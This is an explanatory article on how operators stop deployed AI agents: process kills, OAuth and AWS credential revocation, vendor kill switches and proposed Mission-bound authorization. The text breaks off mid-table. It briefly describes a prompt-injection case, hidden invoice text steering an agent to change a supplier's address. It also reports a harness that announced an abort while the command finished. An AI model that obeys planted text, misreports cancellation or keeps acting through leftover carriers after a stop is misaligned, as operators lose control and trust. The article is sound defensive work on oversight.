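# Stopping deployed AI agents: ending the task versus revoking or expiring credentials

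## What it takes to stop a deployed agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and outside services over many steps, often unattended. An agent that handles invoices, for example, may read them from an accounting system, look up suppliers at another company and send payments. Each service requires proof that a person gave the agent access, so the agent sends credentials, which are strings of data, with its requests. The agent may also hand part of the task to a second agent (a sub-agent), schedule jobs for later, or hold a connection open for hours.

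A deployed agent is harder to stop than an ordinary program. Suppose a finance manager orders an invoice agent to stop at noon. An engineer kills the process, meaning the running copy of the program, and the operating system confirms that it has exited. At 12:20 a payment still goes out, though no component has failed, because the agent queued it that morning and a different program processes the queue. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agent permissions, describes the general pattern, in which delayed operations can outlast the approvals behind them and a sub-agent can carry on after its parent has changed the plan.

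An operator can end an agent's access in three main ways: by waiting for its credentials to expire, cancelling them one at a time, or ending the single record of the approved task from which they all derive. Comparing them requires a definition of "stopped" that doesn't depend on whether the program is still running.

### What counts as a stop

An effect is an action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment or a sent message. Planning a payment or submitting it for approval is not an effect. Whether an effect happened before or after a stop depends on the moment assigned to it, which two recent papers define slightly differently. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a set of tests on the stop controls of agent software, uses the commit point, after which the tool can no longer take the action back on its own. For an email, that is the handoff for delivery. *Authorization Revocation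 for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the last point at which anything checks permission, and treats whatever follows, such as delivery or settlement, as part of the same effect.

The two moments coincide for most actions, but they differ for a payment that a bank accepts at 11:00 for execution at 12:20. If the bank won't check permission again, the effect happened at 11:00 under Zhu and Wang's rule, an hour before the manager's order, even though the money moves afterwards. Under Khan's rule, the effect has not happened while the payer's software can still withdraw the instruction. Anyone who promises that an agent "will have no effects after noon" needs to specify which rule they mean.

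A stop is the point after which no service accepts a new effect under the task. The stop delay is the time from the order to stop until the last effect that a service accepts. In the opening example, the process ended within seconds of the order, but the stop delay was 20 minutes. Khan measures the delay from slightly later, when the caller sees the software report that the run has ended. That is a fair test of the software, but the order is the better starting point for an operator, because a payment accepted during a slow cancellation costs as much as any other.

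The first evidence of a stop that operators see is process exit, which shows only that one process ended. A message that work has been cancelled can show even less. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) includes a small test of this on one harness, the program that runs a model and its tools. The tester pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. In all three runs, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and produced its side effect, and the harness then exited with the code for success. Three runs of one program in one mode are not much evidence about agents in general, but Khan also found actions taking effect after a reported cancellation or timeout in several widely used open-source frameworks. The makers of those frameworks never formally promised otherwise, but Khan objects that words like "cancel" lead operators to assume a guarantee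 that the software doesn't provide.

Zhu and Wang use the term "carrier" for anything through which authority outlives the program that started the work, such as a credential, a session, a queued job, a timer, a sub-agent, a reservation at another company, or a record telling some service to retry later. Revoking a credential closes one carrier and may leave the rest open. In a case Zhu and Wang construct, the agent has already put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then does everything that seems necessary: they receive a successful reply to the cancellation request, revoke the token that started the work, and watch the local process exit. Although all three observations are true, a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

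The same case shows why switching off everything is a poor remedy. The remote worker may also serve a second task that somebody else approved and nobody wants to stop. So a stop applies to one task, and other work on the same machines can legitimately continue.

Stopping an agent also does not undo its completed actions or take back information it has already read. If the bank accepted a payment at 11:55, before the stop, getting the money back requires a refund or a reversal, which is a separate job with its own permissions.

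### How an agent gets its access

The usual standard for delegated access on the web is OAuth. Before OAuth, a person who wanted one application to use another on their behalf had to give the first application their password for the second. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that this gave the first application far more access than it needed, and that the person could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application using that password. OAuth was created partly to let people withdraw one application's access without affecting the others, so it gives each application its own credentials.

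Hardt defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here the company or its finance manager. The client is the application that wants access, here the agent. The authorization server issues tokens to the client after the owner approves. The resource server is the service the agent acts on, such as the accounting system, and it accepts or rejects each token. One authorization server can issue tokens for many resource servers, and a different organization may run each one.

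The agent asks the owner for approval, normally through the authorization server, which identifies the owner and obtains consent. The agent receives a grant, a credential that represents the approval, and exchanges it for an access token, which it sends to the resource server with each request. The token gives the agent limited permissions for a limited time, often much shorter than the task.

To keep working past that period, the agent may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the authorization server in exchange for new access tokens. An agent that runs for eight hours on five-minute access tokens has to request a new one about a hundred times, and the server can refuse each time.

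Whether an agent can keep using a revoked token depends on how the resource server checks it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two designs. In one, the token only refers to data stored at the authorization server, so each time an agent presents the token, the resource server has to ask that server whether it is still valid, a query called introspection. In the other, the token contains a digital signature and everything needed for the decision, so the resource server can check it offline.

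The steps of the offline check matter a good deal for stopping an agent. Under the rules that Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, sets out for a common signed format, the resource server confirms that:

- the token is of the right type;
- it comes from the expected authorization server;
- it names this resource server as its intended recipient;
- its signature matches a key that the authorization server has provided;
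- the current time is before the token's expiry.

None of the checks on this list depends on whether the owner still approves. If a manager withdraws approval at noon, an unexpired signed token still passes every check at 12:01. It may also pass briefly after it expires, because Bertocci allows some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes, for clocks that are out of sync. An expiry date is mandatory, but the authorization server sets it, and the sample token in the standard lasts about 245 days.

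In OAuth, a policy change made after an access token is created does not reach a service that checks tokens offline. This gap follows from a deliberate design choice. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a successor to OAuth 2.0, explains that the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a new access token. This avoids having to copy every policy to every service and keep the copies in step, or having each service call a central policy server on each request.

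### Three ways to end the access

A credential expires when it reaches a preset time, without anyone having to act. An authorization server that relies on expiry issues access tokens that last a few minutes, so the agent must keep requesting new ones. Once renewals stop, any remaining tokens expire within minutes. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe short-lived, renewable access tokens as a way to limit how long access can continue after a revocation. Zhu and Wang mention a heartbeat version, in which the credential stays valid only while a controlling program keeps renewing it, so losing the controller also ends access.

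Revoking a single credential requires identifying it. In the procedure that Lodderstedt and colleagues standardized, the client sends the token and proof of its own identity to a special address at the authorization server. The server checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it. Servers that follow the standard must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. Revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant, if the server can revoke access tokens. Revoking an access token may also revoke the refresh token, depending on the server's policy. An operator whose agent holds tokens from several authorization servers has to repeat the procedure at each one.

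A newer proposal, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), has the authorization server store a task record, called a Mission, of the work a person approved, with its limits, end date and current state. The server checks that the Mission is still active before it issues or renews any token under it, including tokens for sub-agents. An authorized person can end the Mission by its identifier, without needing a token, and the server then refuses all further token requests under it. Access tokens already issued remain valid until they expire, although a resource server may use introspection to find out sooner that the Mission has ended. The proposal is an individual draft from July 2026 that no standards body has adopted. An exploratory draft, *AAuth-Mission* (Hardt, 2026), also builds authorization around a "mission", a term borrowed from the military practice of giving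 a subordinate unit an objective.

### An invoice agent with orders to stop at noon

We can compare these approaches using a hypothetical case. A finance manager approves an invoice agent to work from 09:00 to 17:00, but orders it to stop at 12:00. The agent then has six carriers outstanding.

The agent holds three tokens. The first is a refresh token, which the company's authorization server has set to expire with the approval at 17:00. The second is a five-minute access token for the accounting system, issued at 11:58. (McGuinness's worked example, an agent that reconciles a quarter's invoices and posts adjustments under $500, also uses a five-minute lifetime.) The third is a 60-minute access token, issued at 11:50, for a customer-records service that an outside provider runs. The agent also opened a database connection at 10:30. A sub-agent, running as a separate process with its own token,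 is matching invoices to deliveries. A payment job is queued for 12:20, when a worker program will submit it to the payment service using the worker's own credential.

Suppose that the engineer kills the agent's process at 12:00 and does nothing else.

| Carrier | Still live after the kill? | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh token | Yes | 17:00 |
| Access token for the accounting system | Yes | 12:03 |
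| Access token for the customer-records provider | Yes | 12:50 |
| Database connection | Only if a separate program, such as a shared connection pool, holds it | No fixed end |
| Sub-agent and its token | Yes | The token's expiry, or later if the sub-agent can renew it |
| Queued payment | Yes | Runs at 12:20 |

Killing the process stops the agent's model from choosing new actions and normally closes any connection that belonged to that process alone. The tokens do nothing until a program presents them, but that can easily happen. Agent platforms commonly save a task's state so that work can resume after a crash, and a process restarted automatically at 12:10 could load the refresh token from where the old process left it.

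The times in the table are therefore limits, and the actual stop delay depends on when the last effect occurs. If the queued payment is the only effect after noon, the delay is 20 minutes. If a leftover helper program updates a customer record at 12:49, the delay is 49 minutes. A restarted agent with a working refresh token could go on paying invoices until 17:00, five hours after the manager told it to stop.

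## Finding and revoking an agent's credentials

Few organizations today have a single task record that they could end. An operator who wants to cut off the invoice agent has to find its credentials and cancel them service by service, in roughly this order:

1. List what the agent holds at each service: refresh tokens, access tokens, cloud sessions and static keys (long-lived secrets, often called API keys, that usually have no expiry date).
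2. Stop every authorization server and cloud platform from issuing the agent anything new.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens.
4. Revoke the access tokens where the service allows it, and write down when the others expire.
5. Rotate the static keys, which means giving a new key to the programs that should keep working and deleting the old one.
6. Disable the accounts behind the credentials.

Finding an agent's credentials is often the slowest step. Credentials are stored in configuration files, in secret stores and in the saved state that lets a task resume after a crash. A copy that the agent passed to a helper script may be in none of these places, so the operator should also check each service's list of the credentials it has issued. Some companies don't know which agents they have. The security company CrowdStrike offers a sensor that finds AI agents on Windows and macOS machines, including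 unapproved ones, and shows who deployed each, but the operator still has to work out which credentials each agent holds.

The operator should move to step 2 without waiting for a complete list, because the agent can collect new credentials while the old ones are being listed. Suppose the operator starts with the access tokens instead, and the accounting system checks every token with the authorization server. At 12:00 the operator revokes a token that would have expired at 12:03, and the agent's next request fails. Client software commonly treats such a failure as an ordinary expiry, so the agent sends in its refresh token and gets a new access token, which isn't on the operator's list and works until 12:05. Unless the server cancels the refresh token along with the access token, this could repeat until the refresh token expires at 17:00.

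Static keys come fifth because other programs may use the same key, and deleting it before they have a replacement stops them too. I would not follow the order rigidly here.

An agent can do less harm with a token that expires in three minutes than with a static key, which has no expiry date. If the agent can spend money with a static key, the operator should delete that key immediately and accept the disruption.

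An operator who deletes an agent's registration too early may be unable to send a standard revocation request, because the request has to include the agent's own proof of identity. For step 2, it is safer to suspend the agent's right to new tokens and leave the registration in place.

Disabling an account also doesn't reliably cancel the credentials under it. For example, Elastic has a product that lets outside AI applications use a company's Elastic tools. According to its guide *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, if a company removes a user from its identity provider, the service where employees sign in, that user's connections stay active until someone revokes them by hand.

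### Revoking one token

The standard revocation request identifies exactly one token and can include a hint about its type. If the hint is wrong, the server must also search its other token types.

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request for clients to revoke tokens they no longer need, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls an application. They state that the standard is not generally meant as a countermeasure against token theft and abuse. Its use is limited when the agent itself is the problem, because the operator needs a copy of the token and a way to identify themselves as the agent. Without these, the operator depends on whatever administrative controls the server offers.

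It is easy to misread a 200 reply from the server, which means either that the server has revoked the token or that the token was already invalid. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that the client has what it wanted in both cases and couldn't do anything useful with an error. But if the operator pastes in a truncated token, or an old refresh token that the server has since replaced, the server may still reply with 200 while the agent's current token keeps working.

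If the server answers a revocation request with HTTP code 503 (service unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists and may try again later. A server that cannot revoke access tokens returns the error "unsupported_token_type", so the operator has to wait for the token to expire.

On such a server, revoking the refresh token doesn't complete step 4 either. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the access tokens remain valid after the refresh token is revoked, and they tell organizations to include this in their risk analysis.

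A successful revocation can take time to reach every server. The standard calls for immediate invalidation, but Lodderstedt and colleagues concede that some servers may learn of it before others. They ask implementers to keep the delay small but don't specify a maximum. Another server could therefore still accept the token five seconds after the revocation is confirmed. Services that check tokens offline need a separate message from the authorization server to learn of the revocation, and in 2013 no standard for that existed.

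### Revoking everything for one user

An operator who has no copy of the tokens could instead name the person who approved them. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request in which a security tool or identity provider sends a user's email address or other identifier to an authorization server. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens, should invalidate the access tokens, and must make the user log in again before it issues new tokens. Parecki works at the identity company Okta, and the proposal is an Internet-Draft that expired on 29 August 2026.

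The success reply, code 204, means only that revocation has begun. Parecki recognizes that cancelling signed access tokens may be technically impossible, so a server can send this reply without ever cancelling one. Servers can optionally send a second notice once they have revoked all the tokens and enforced the new login. A security team that needs confirmation has to find out beforehand whether its provider sends the notice.

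For the invoice agent, the identifier would be the finance manager's. The request would log the manager out on every device and cut off every other application that acts for the manager through that server. Those applications might include a second agent halfway through the payroll. Parecki acknowledges these effects and warns that an attacker who could send such requests would have a new way to lock people out. The draft therefore recommends narrow credentials for whoever sends the requests.

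The same request can also stop too little. Some agents get tokens in their own name, with no user attached, and a request about the manager wouldn't cover those. It wouldn't cover the payment worker's credential either, so the 12:20 payment would still go out. Each request also reaches only one authorization server.

The block on new tokens ends when the manager logs in again, and a manager locked out at noon will probably do that within minutes. Parecki requires a new login but no new approval of the agent. The old refresh token remains invalid, but if the server has stored the earlier approval, the agent might get a new token by sending the manager through a routine login page.

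### Revoking sessions on a cloud platform

Agents that work on a cloud platform often hold temporary credentials. On Amazon's platform, AWS, a program "assumes" a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receives credentials for one session. According to AWS, a role session lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can extend that to 12 hours.

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS evaluates their permissions at each request, so an administrator can remove all those permissions while the credentials remain valid.

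AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can revoke an agent's credentials by attaching a rule named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to its role. The rule denies every action on every resource to any session whose credentials were issued before a chosen time. If the agent opened a 12-hour session at 11:30, a rule set to 12:00 blocks that session from then on, though its credentials would otherwise have worked until 23:30. AWS has no separate command for ending a session. The "revoke sessions" option in the web console adds this same rule, according to an answer on the community forum AWS re:Post.

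The rule applies to everyone who uses the role. If the invoice agent shares its role with a backup program, the backup program's current session fails too. The backup program can then assume the role again, because the rule doesn't apply to sessions that start later, but so can the agent. The operator therefore has to withdraw the agent's right to assume the role before adding the rule. To avoid interrupting the backup program, an administrator can instead write a narrower rule, also documented by AWS, that denies only particular sessions.

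The rule does not affect long-term keys. AWS explains that only requests signed with temporary credentials carry an issue time, so the rule has nothing to compare for other requests. If an agent had both a role session and a long-term key, it would lose the session but could still use the key.

Whoever is on call also needs permission to change the role's policies, which a company should arrange before an emergency. Administrators can't edit roles from IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-on service, so they have to revoke those sessions through that service.

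### What current kill switches do

Vendors advertise "kill switches" for agents, but they use the term for different controls. Okta's is a manual procedure in which administrators disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the associated authorization server. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them. Okta's switch therefore covers step 2 of the procedure above and leaves steps 3 and 4 to the operator. Disabling the authorization server also prevents any other application that relies on it from obtaining new tokens.

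Okta's switch has no automatic triggers yet, so a policy violation or anomalous behavior does not activate it. The company plans to add them. Until then, it advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding manually.

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. The available version blocks an agent's connection to its model at a gateway, a server that the agent's requests to the model pass through, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026).

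A CrowdStrike press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) goes further, describing a defender who can terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again and cut off its network access. But according to EconoTimes, CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the agent's machine "soon", without giving a date, and is still developing the controls for identities, cloud environments and online applications. CrowdStrike's own summary (2026) supports the narrower account, describing the product as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment.

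Blocking the model would have about the same effect on the invoice agent as killing its process, and would not affect its tokens or the queued payment. An agent that can reach a model without going through the gateway could continue. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner quoted by Slashdot, calls the product an emergency brake and "not a rewind button". Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly a company detects abnormal behavior and which environments the product covers.

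Elastic lets administrators revoke either one user's connection or the whole client application. A user whose connection is revoked may reconnect by going through authorization again. Revoking the application ends every user's connection to it, and existing tokens fail the next time Elastic validates them. Before an administrator confirms this wider option, Elastic shows how many active connections it will affect, which helps an operator in a hurry avoid stopping other people's work.

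### Choosing how long tokens last

When a service checks tokens offline, the operator can't shorten the life of a token the agent already has. The agent keeps its access until the token expires, so the delay depends on the token lifetime chosen at setup. In the worst case, the agent renewed its token just before the server stopped issuing new ones, and the wait is the full lifetime plus any leeway for clock differences. If the order to stop comes at a random moment between renewals, the average wait is half the lifetime.

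Shorter token lifetimes mean more requests to the authorization server. The table is for agents that renew each token only when it expires. The last column is for 1,000 agents that each use three services.

| Token lifetime | Tokens per service in eight hours | Longest wait | Average wait | Requests per second, 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 50 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 10 |
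| 15 minutes | 32 | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 3.3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.8 |

A modern server can handle 50 requests per second, so reliability is probably a bigger problem than request load. If the authorization server fails for ten minutes, every agent using five-minute tokens loses access before the server recovers. With 60-minute tokens, only about one agent in six would have its token expire during the failure.

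The benefit of a shorter token lifetime depends on what the token allows. McGuinness's example agent posts accounting adjustments of under $500. If such an agent went wrong and posted one every ten seconds, it could make 30 adjustments, worth almost $15,000, before a five-minute token expired. With a 60-minute token, it could make 360, worth almost $180,000. A company can reasonably accept an hour for a token that only reads a product catalogue and insist on a few minutes for one that moves money.

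The platform may limit the choice of credential lifetime. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* gives a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of 36 hours, so a company that wants a delay shorter than 15 minutes on AWS has to change permissions as well.

Short lifetimes do nothing by themselves to stop a running agent, which simply renews until the server refuses or its refresh token expires.

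### The invoice agent after its credentials are revoked

Suppose the operator completes all six steps at 12:00, and both the accounting system and the customer-records provider check tokens offline. The agent can no longer renew its tokens, but its accounting token still works until 12:03 and its customer-records token until 12:50, plus any clock leeway. The 47-minute difference comes only from the tokens' lifetimes and issue times. If both services had used five-minute tokens, the agent would have lost access to both by 12:05.

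The payment at 12:20 still goes out. The operator could prevent it by revoking the payment worker's credential, but that would also hold up every other payment the worker handles. The credential contains nothing that links it to the invoice task.

The expected expiry times also help the operator find credentials they missed. The accounting system may still accept the agent's known credential at 12:02, but if it accepts a request from the agent at 12:30, after that credential should have expired, the agent must have another way in, such as a static key that nobody listed. The service's log may identify the credential, and the operator can then revoke it and look for others from the same source. The operator can't run the same check at the customer-records provider until after 12:50, and may need the provider's help to see its logs.

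If the authorization server rejects an attempt to use the old refresh token at 12:15, the revocation has worked, but some program is still running and may hold other credentials. A search for the agent's name would miss the 12:20 payment, which the payment service records under the worker's name, so the operator has to search for the invoices and suppliers in the task.

A log that shows no activity is weaker evidence, because a program that runs once a week can leave its key unused for days. The operator can check when each remaining key was last used and compare that with the schedules of any jobs the agent created. Trying each deleted key against its service is also worthwhile, since some services have accepted keys for a while after deletion.

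## Ending the task record from which credentials derive

An operator who revokes credentials one by one has to find them first, because ordinary OAuth doesn't connect a token to the task it serves. As a result, McGuinness explains, every token can be valid and every request within its permissions while no component checks whether the person still approves of the work. The records that servers already keep don't help much. An access token's identifier identifies only that token. A refresh token lets the agent continue without recording which task it is continuing. A consent record shows that someone once agreed, but has no effect on what happens afterwards.

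McGuinness's Mission, the authorization server's record of an approved task, is meant to provide the missing link between a task and its tokens. For this to work, the server has to track from the start which tokens belong to which task.

### From a request to a stored record

The agent first sends the server a structured description of the task, which McGuinness calls a Mission Intent. The description must contain a goal in plain language, the addresses of the services the agent needs, and an end date. It can also include limits in plain language, a list of the exact permissions the agent is requesting, and a cap on how many times the server may issue tokens. The agent sends the description directly to the server because someone could alter a request that passes through the user's browser. The server still treats it as an untrusted proposal.

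The server works out the permissions from that proposal. Each entry names one service, the actions the agent may take there, and any constraints, such as a maximum amount per action. The server can't add a service that the agent didn't ask for.

Local policy determines how a server turns a request such as "reconcile the invoices" into a list of actions, and two servers may produce different lists from the same request. McGuinness prefers that the agent propose exact permissions and the server only narrow them. In that case, the same request under the same policy version must give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the step. A server may also generate permissions from free text, possibly with an AI model, but McGuinness considers this the least portable method and asks servers that use it to disclose that their results can vary.

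A person then approves the permissions. The draft requires the consent screen to show the derived list as well as the goal, because the two may not match. For example, an agent could give its goal as "tidy up the supplier records", and the server could derive a permission to delete them. The screen must also make the agent's wording look different from the server's list, so that an agent can't write a goal that passes for a permission.

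At the moment of approval, the server stores the Mission. A record for the invoice agent might look like this, using the draft's field names with invented values and leaving out several required fields:

```json
{
  "id": "msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z",
  "issuer": "https://login.company.example",
  "state": "active",
  "intent": { "goal": "Check and pay supplier invoices" },
  "authority_set": [
    { "resource": "https://accounts.company.example",
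      "actions": ["invoices.read", "adjustments.post"],
      "constraints": {
        "max_amount": { "amount": "500.00", "currency": "USD" } } },
    { "resource": "https://customers.provider.example",
      "actions": ["records.read", "records.update"] }
  ],
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:9fK2...",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-07T17:00:00Z"
}
```

Only the state can change after approval. If the agent later needs a third service or a higher limit, a person has to approve again. The server computes the `authority_hash` by running the list of permissions, together with its own address, through the SHA-256 hash function, so any later change to the list would give a different value. A second hash does the same for the agent's description of the task. The server has to keep the record for a declared period after the Mission ends, so an investigator can still see what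 the person approved.

### What each token carries

Each access token contains the permissions it grants, which may be the whole list or a narrower part of it. It also contains a `mission` claim, meaning a field inside the signed token:

```json
"mission": {
  "id": "msn_Jt5wQ0cXe7RbUa2LkM9z",
  "issuer": "https://login.company.example",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:9fK2..."
}
```

McGuinness recommends that services log the identifier with every request. After a stop, an operator could search each log for that one string instead of the names of the agent, its sub-agents and suppliers.

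The hash is less useful to an operator. It covers the full list of permissions, so a service that receives a token with only part of the list can't recompute it. It also doesn't uniquely identify a task. If the finance manager approves the same permissions every morning, each day's Mission has the same hash but a different identifier. McGuinness therefore forbids using the hash to refer to a Mission, since an operator who used it to choose which Mission to revoke could stop the wrong day's work.

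A task identifier in a token doesn't stop anything by itself, because a vendor could add it as a label and never check the record behind it. McGuinness states that such a product doesn't implement the draft and must not be described as implementing it. A buyer can check this by revoking a test Mission and seeing whether the server refuses the next renewal.

### The check before each new token

A Mission is active, revoked, or expired. It becomes active when the person approves it, revoked when the server receives an authorized order to end it, and expired when its end date passes. A revoked or expired Mission cannot become active again.

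The server must confirm that the Mission is active before it issues any token. This applies when the agent collects its first token, when it uses a refresh token, and when it or a sub-agent exchanges one access token for another. If the Mission is in any other state, the server refuses with the error `invalid_grant`. The agent can't get around the refusal by naming a different Mission, because the server looks up the Mission from the credential the agent presents and doesn't issue tokens based on an identifier alone.

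McGuinness requires the server to check the task's state and issue the token atomically, as a single step that no other change can interrupt. Otherwise, the server could read the state as active at noon, receive an administrator's revocation five milliseconds later, and then issue a 60-minute token based on what it had read. The agent would hold a token issued after the stop and valid until 13:00. When the check and issuance are atomic, the request for a token fails if the revocation comes first.

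This is stricter than the standard for revoking single tokens, which sets no maximum delay. A company that runs its authorization server on several machines can't let each machine rely on its own slightly outdated copy of the Mission.

#### Who can revoke a Mission

The person whose access the agent uses, the person who approved the task (often the same person) and an administrator can each revoke a Mission by its identifier. They don't need a copy of a token, which the standard revocation request would require.

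McGuinness requires every deployment to offer an authenticated way to revoke a Mission but doesn't define the request, leaving a standardized interface to a companion draft. Staff who may have to stop an agent at night therefore need to learn their own vendor's command beforehand. Revoking the agent's refresh token doesn't necessarily end the Mission, because a server may treat it that way only if its documentation says so.

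#### End dates and caps

The server can't issue a token that lasts longer than its Mission. If the Mission ends at 17:00 and tokens normally last an hour, a token issued at 16:50 lasts ten minutes. When a task reaches its scheduled end, its tokens therefore expire by then too, though they may work slightly longer if the system allows for clock differences. If someone revokes the task early, tokens already issued can keep working for up to a full token lifetime.

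The optional cap on issuance also lets the server cut off an agent without anyone acting. McGuinness's example sets the cap at 200. An agent that keeps renewing one five-minute token would reach it in just under 17 hours, and an agent stuck in a loop of token requests would reach it much sooner. The server counts each successful request once, even if it issues an access token and a refresh token together.

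The cap is a poor limit on damage, though, because the $500 maximum in the record applies to each action separately, and the agent can make any number of payments with one token. McGuinness leaves total budgets and limits on the number of calls to an experimental companion draft, on the grounds that a limit needs a named party to enforce it.

#### States that a program doesn't recognize

Companion drafts can add states, such as a suspended state for pausing a task. An older program that reads a Mission's state may not recognize the new value. McGuinness requires such a program to accept only the exact value "active" and treat everything else as inactive. Otherwise, a developer might write a check that blocks only revoked and expired Missions, and a suspended agent would keep working wherever that check was used.

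### What the revocation leaves running

The agent's existing access tokens still run until they expire, unless the service uses introspection, and its completed actions stand.

The same authorization server may also issue ordinary tokens outside any Mission, which is a less obvious gap. One of these could give the agent identical permissions without a `mission` claim, and revoking the Mission would not affect it. McGuinness calls this "downgrade by omission". A company that wants a service governed by Missions should issue no other tokens for it, except under a documented exception, and can configure the service to reject any token without the claim. If an accounting system still accepts ordinary tokens alongside Mission tokens, an operator stopping the agent has to search for the ordinary ones.

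The Mission also doesn't show whether a particular action serves the task. Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's address in the customer records. The agent has permission to update those records, so the service accepts the change. McGuinness assumes that attacks of this kind will sometimes succeed. The Mission limits the damage by keeping the server from granting permissions beyond the approved list, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the permissions on the list. The draft can't express a rule such as "may read confidential files and may write documents, but may not copy one into the other".

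For this reason McGuinness divides protection into two tiers. The first, described so far, controls the issuing of tokens. McGuinness considers it sufficient for low-risk work with short-lived tokens and narrow permissions. The second is runtime enforcement, in which a policy service evaluates each consequential action when the agent attempts it and records the decision. *What Runtime Enforcement Adds*, the companion profile for this tier, makes it optional in general but mandatory for any company that claims to enforce Missions at request time. At this tier, the Mission must permit the action, but the policy service makes the final decision under its own current policy.

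The tiers differ in how quickly revoking a Mission stops an agent. In McGuinness's worked example, posting a journal entry is a consequential action. With the first tier alone, the accounting system posts the entry if the token is valid, even if someone revoked the Mission a minute earlier. With the second tier, the system also needs a permit based on the Mission's current state, so it would refuse. A company that can't tolerate a five-minute delay in stopping agents that move money needs the second tier or some other live check, which it can't expect from a product that supports only the first tier.

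### Rich Authorization Requests and consent grants

OAuth already has two mechanisms that resemble parts of a Mission. Rich Authorization Requests, a published OAuth extension, lets an application request detailed permissions, such as posting entries of up to $500 in one ledger. Older OAuth requests used a short label like "accounting". McGuinness uses the extension's format for the permissions in a Mission. On its own, the format expresses what the agent may do, but it doesn't describe the task and has no state that an operator could change to "revoked".

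Grant Management for OAuth 2.0 is closer. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, publishes it as part of its work on FAPI, a set of security profiles first designed for banking. The specification has a server keep a lasting record of what a user consented to, which an application can look up or revoke. McGuinness objects that the record covers only consent to permissions. It does not include the task or a hash of what the person approved, and the specification doesn't make issuing tokens depend on a task's state.

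For stopping an agent, the difference may be smaller than this suggests. In McGuinness's draft, the server attaches each Mission to a single grant, so an operator who can already revoke that grant as a unit should be able to block the agent's refresh token without a Mission. The Mission adds more at token exchange. An agent whose refresh token no longer works may still hold a valid access token, and some servers might let it exchange that token for a new one, whereas a server that has revoked the agent's Mission must refuse the exchange. A company that already has grant management could get part of the benefit now by giving each task its own grant, and McGuinness's draft allows vendors to offer Mission revocation through the same kind of interface.

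### The Mission in AAuth

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a protocol for agents that is separate from OAuth and also includes missions. Each agent signs its requests with its own cryptographic key. A "person server" represents the person the agent works for. It approves missions, logs what the agent asks for, and either issues tokens itself or obtains them from the service's authorization server.

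The approved mission is mainly a text description. The agent proposes it, the person or the person server may revise it, and the server stores the result. The mission's identifier is the SHA-256 hash of the stored bytes, so nobody can later attach the same identifier to a different text. The record can also list approved tools and services, but the protocol doesn't enforce the tool list, and the agent may request access to unlisted services. The person server evaluates each access request against the description and the log.

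An AAuth mission can grow while it runs. If a hotel is full, the agent can submit an update proposing another, and the person server may accept the update itself or ask the person first. The original text stays the same, but the mission then consists of that text plus every accepted update. McGuinness's version requires a new approval for any wider permission. AAuth suits work whose details nobody can predict, but it depends much more on the person server's decisions, and an auditor has to read the whole log to learn what the person approved in total.

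Hardt gives a mission two states, active and terminated, and records the reason for termination separately: completed, revoked, expired, superseded, or ended by an administrator. A terminated mission can never become active again. The earlier *AAuth-Mission* draft sketched six states, including a suspended state from which a task could resume. Under the current version, an operator who wants to pause an agent would have to end its mission and approve a new one. McGuinness requires an end date, but Hardt makes it optional, so a forgotten mission can stay active indefinitely.

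When someone revokes an AAuth mission, the person server denies all further token requests that name it. AAuth recommends but doesn't require that the server also revoke existing tokens by notifying the services that accept them. A service without an address for these notices keeps accepting a token until it expires, which can take up to an hour. McGuinness's core draft doesn't include this notification step.

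Some services accept the agent's general identity token without involving the person server, so ending the mission would not affect the agent's access there. These services cannot receive a revocation of that token, and Hardt recommends that it last at most 24 hours. Missions are optional in AAuth, so the person server needs a rule to prevent a stopped agent from requesting new tokens without naming a mission.

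Neither draft yet specifies how a person sends the order to stop. Hardt, like McGuinness, leaves the controls for administrators to a companion specification.

### How far along the proposals are

Both Mission proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardizes OAuth. Publication does not imply the task force's endorsement. *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, which compares the two proposals, describes both as early-stage and warns that either may change materially before any standardization.

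| Proposal | What the server records | What ending the record does | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed permissions | Nothing, as there is no separate record to end | Published OAuth extension |
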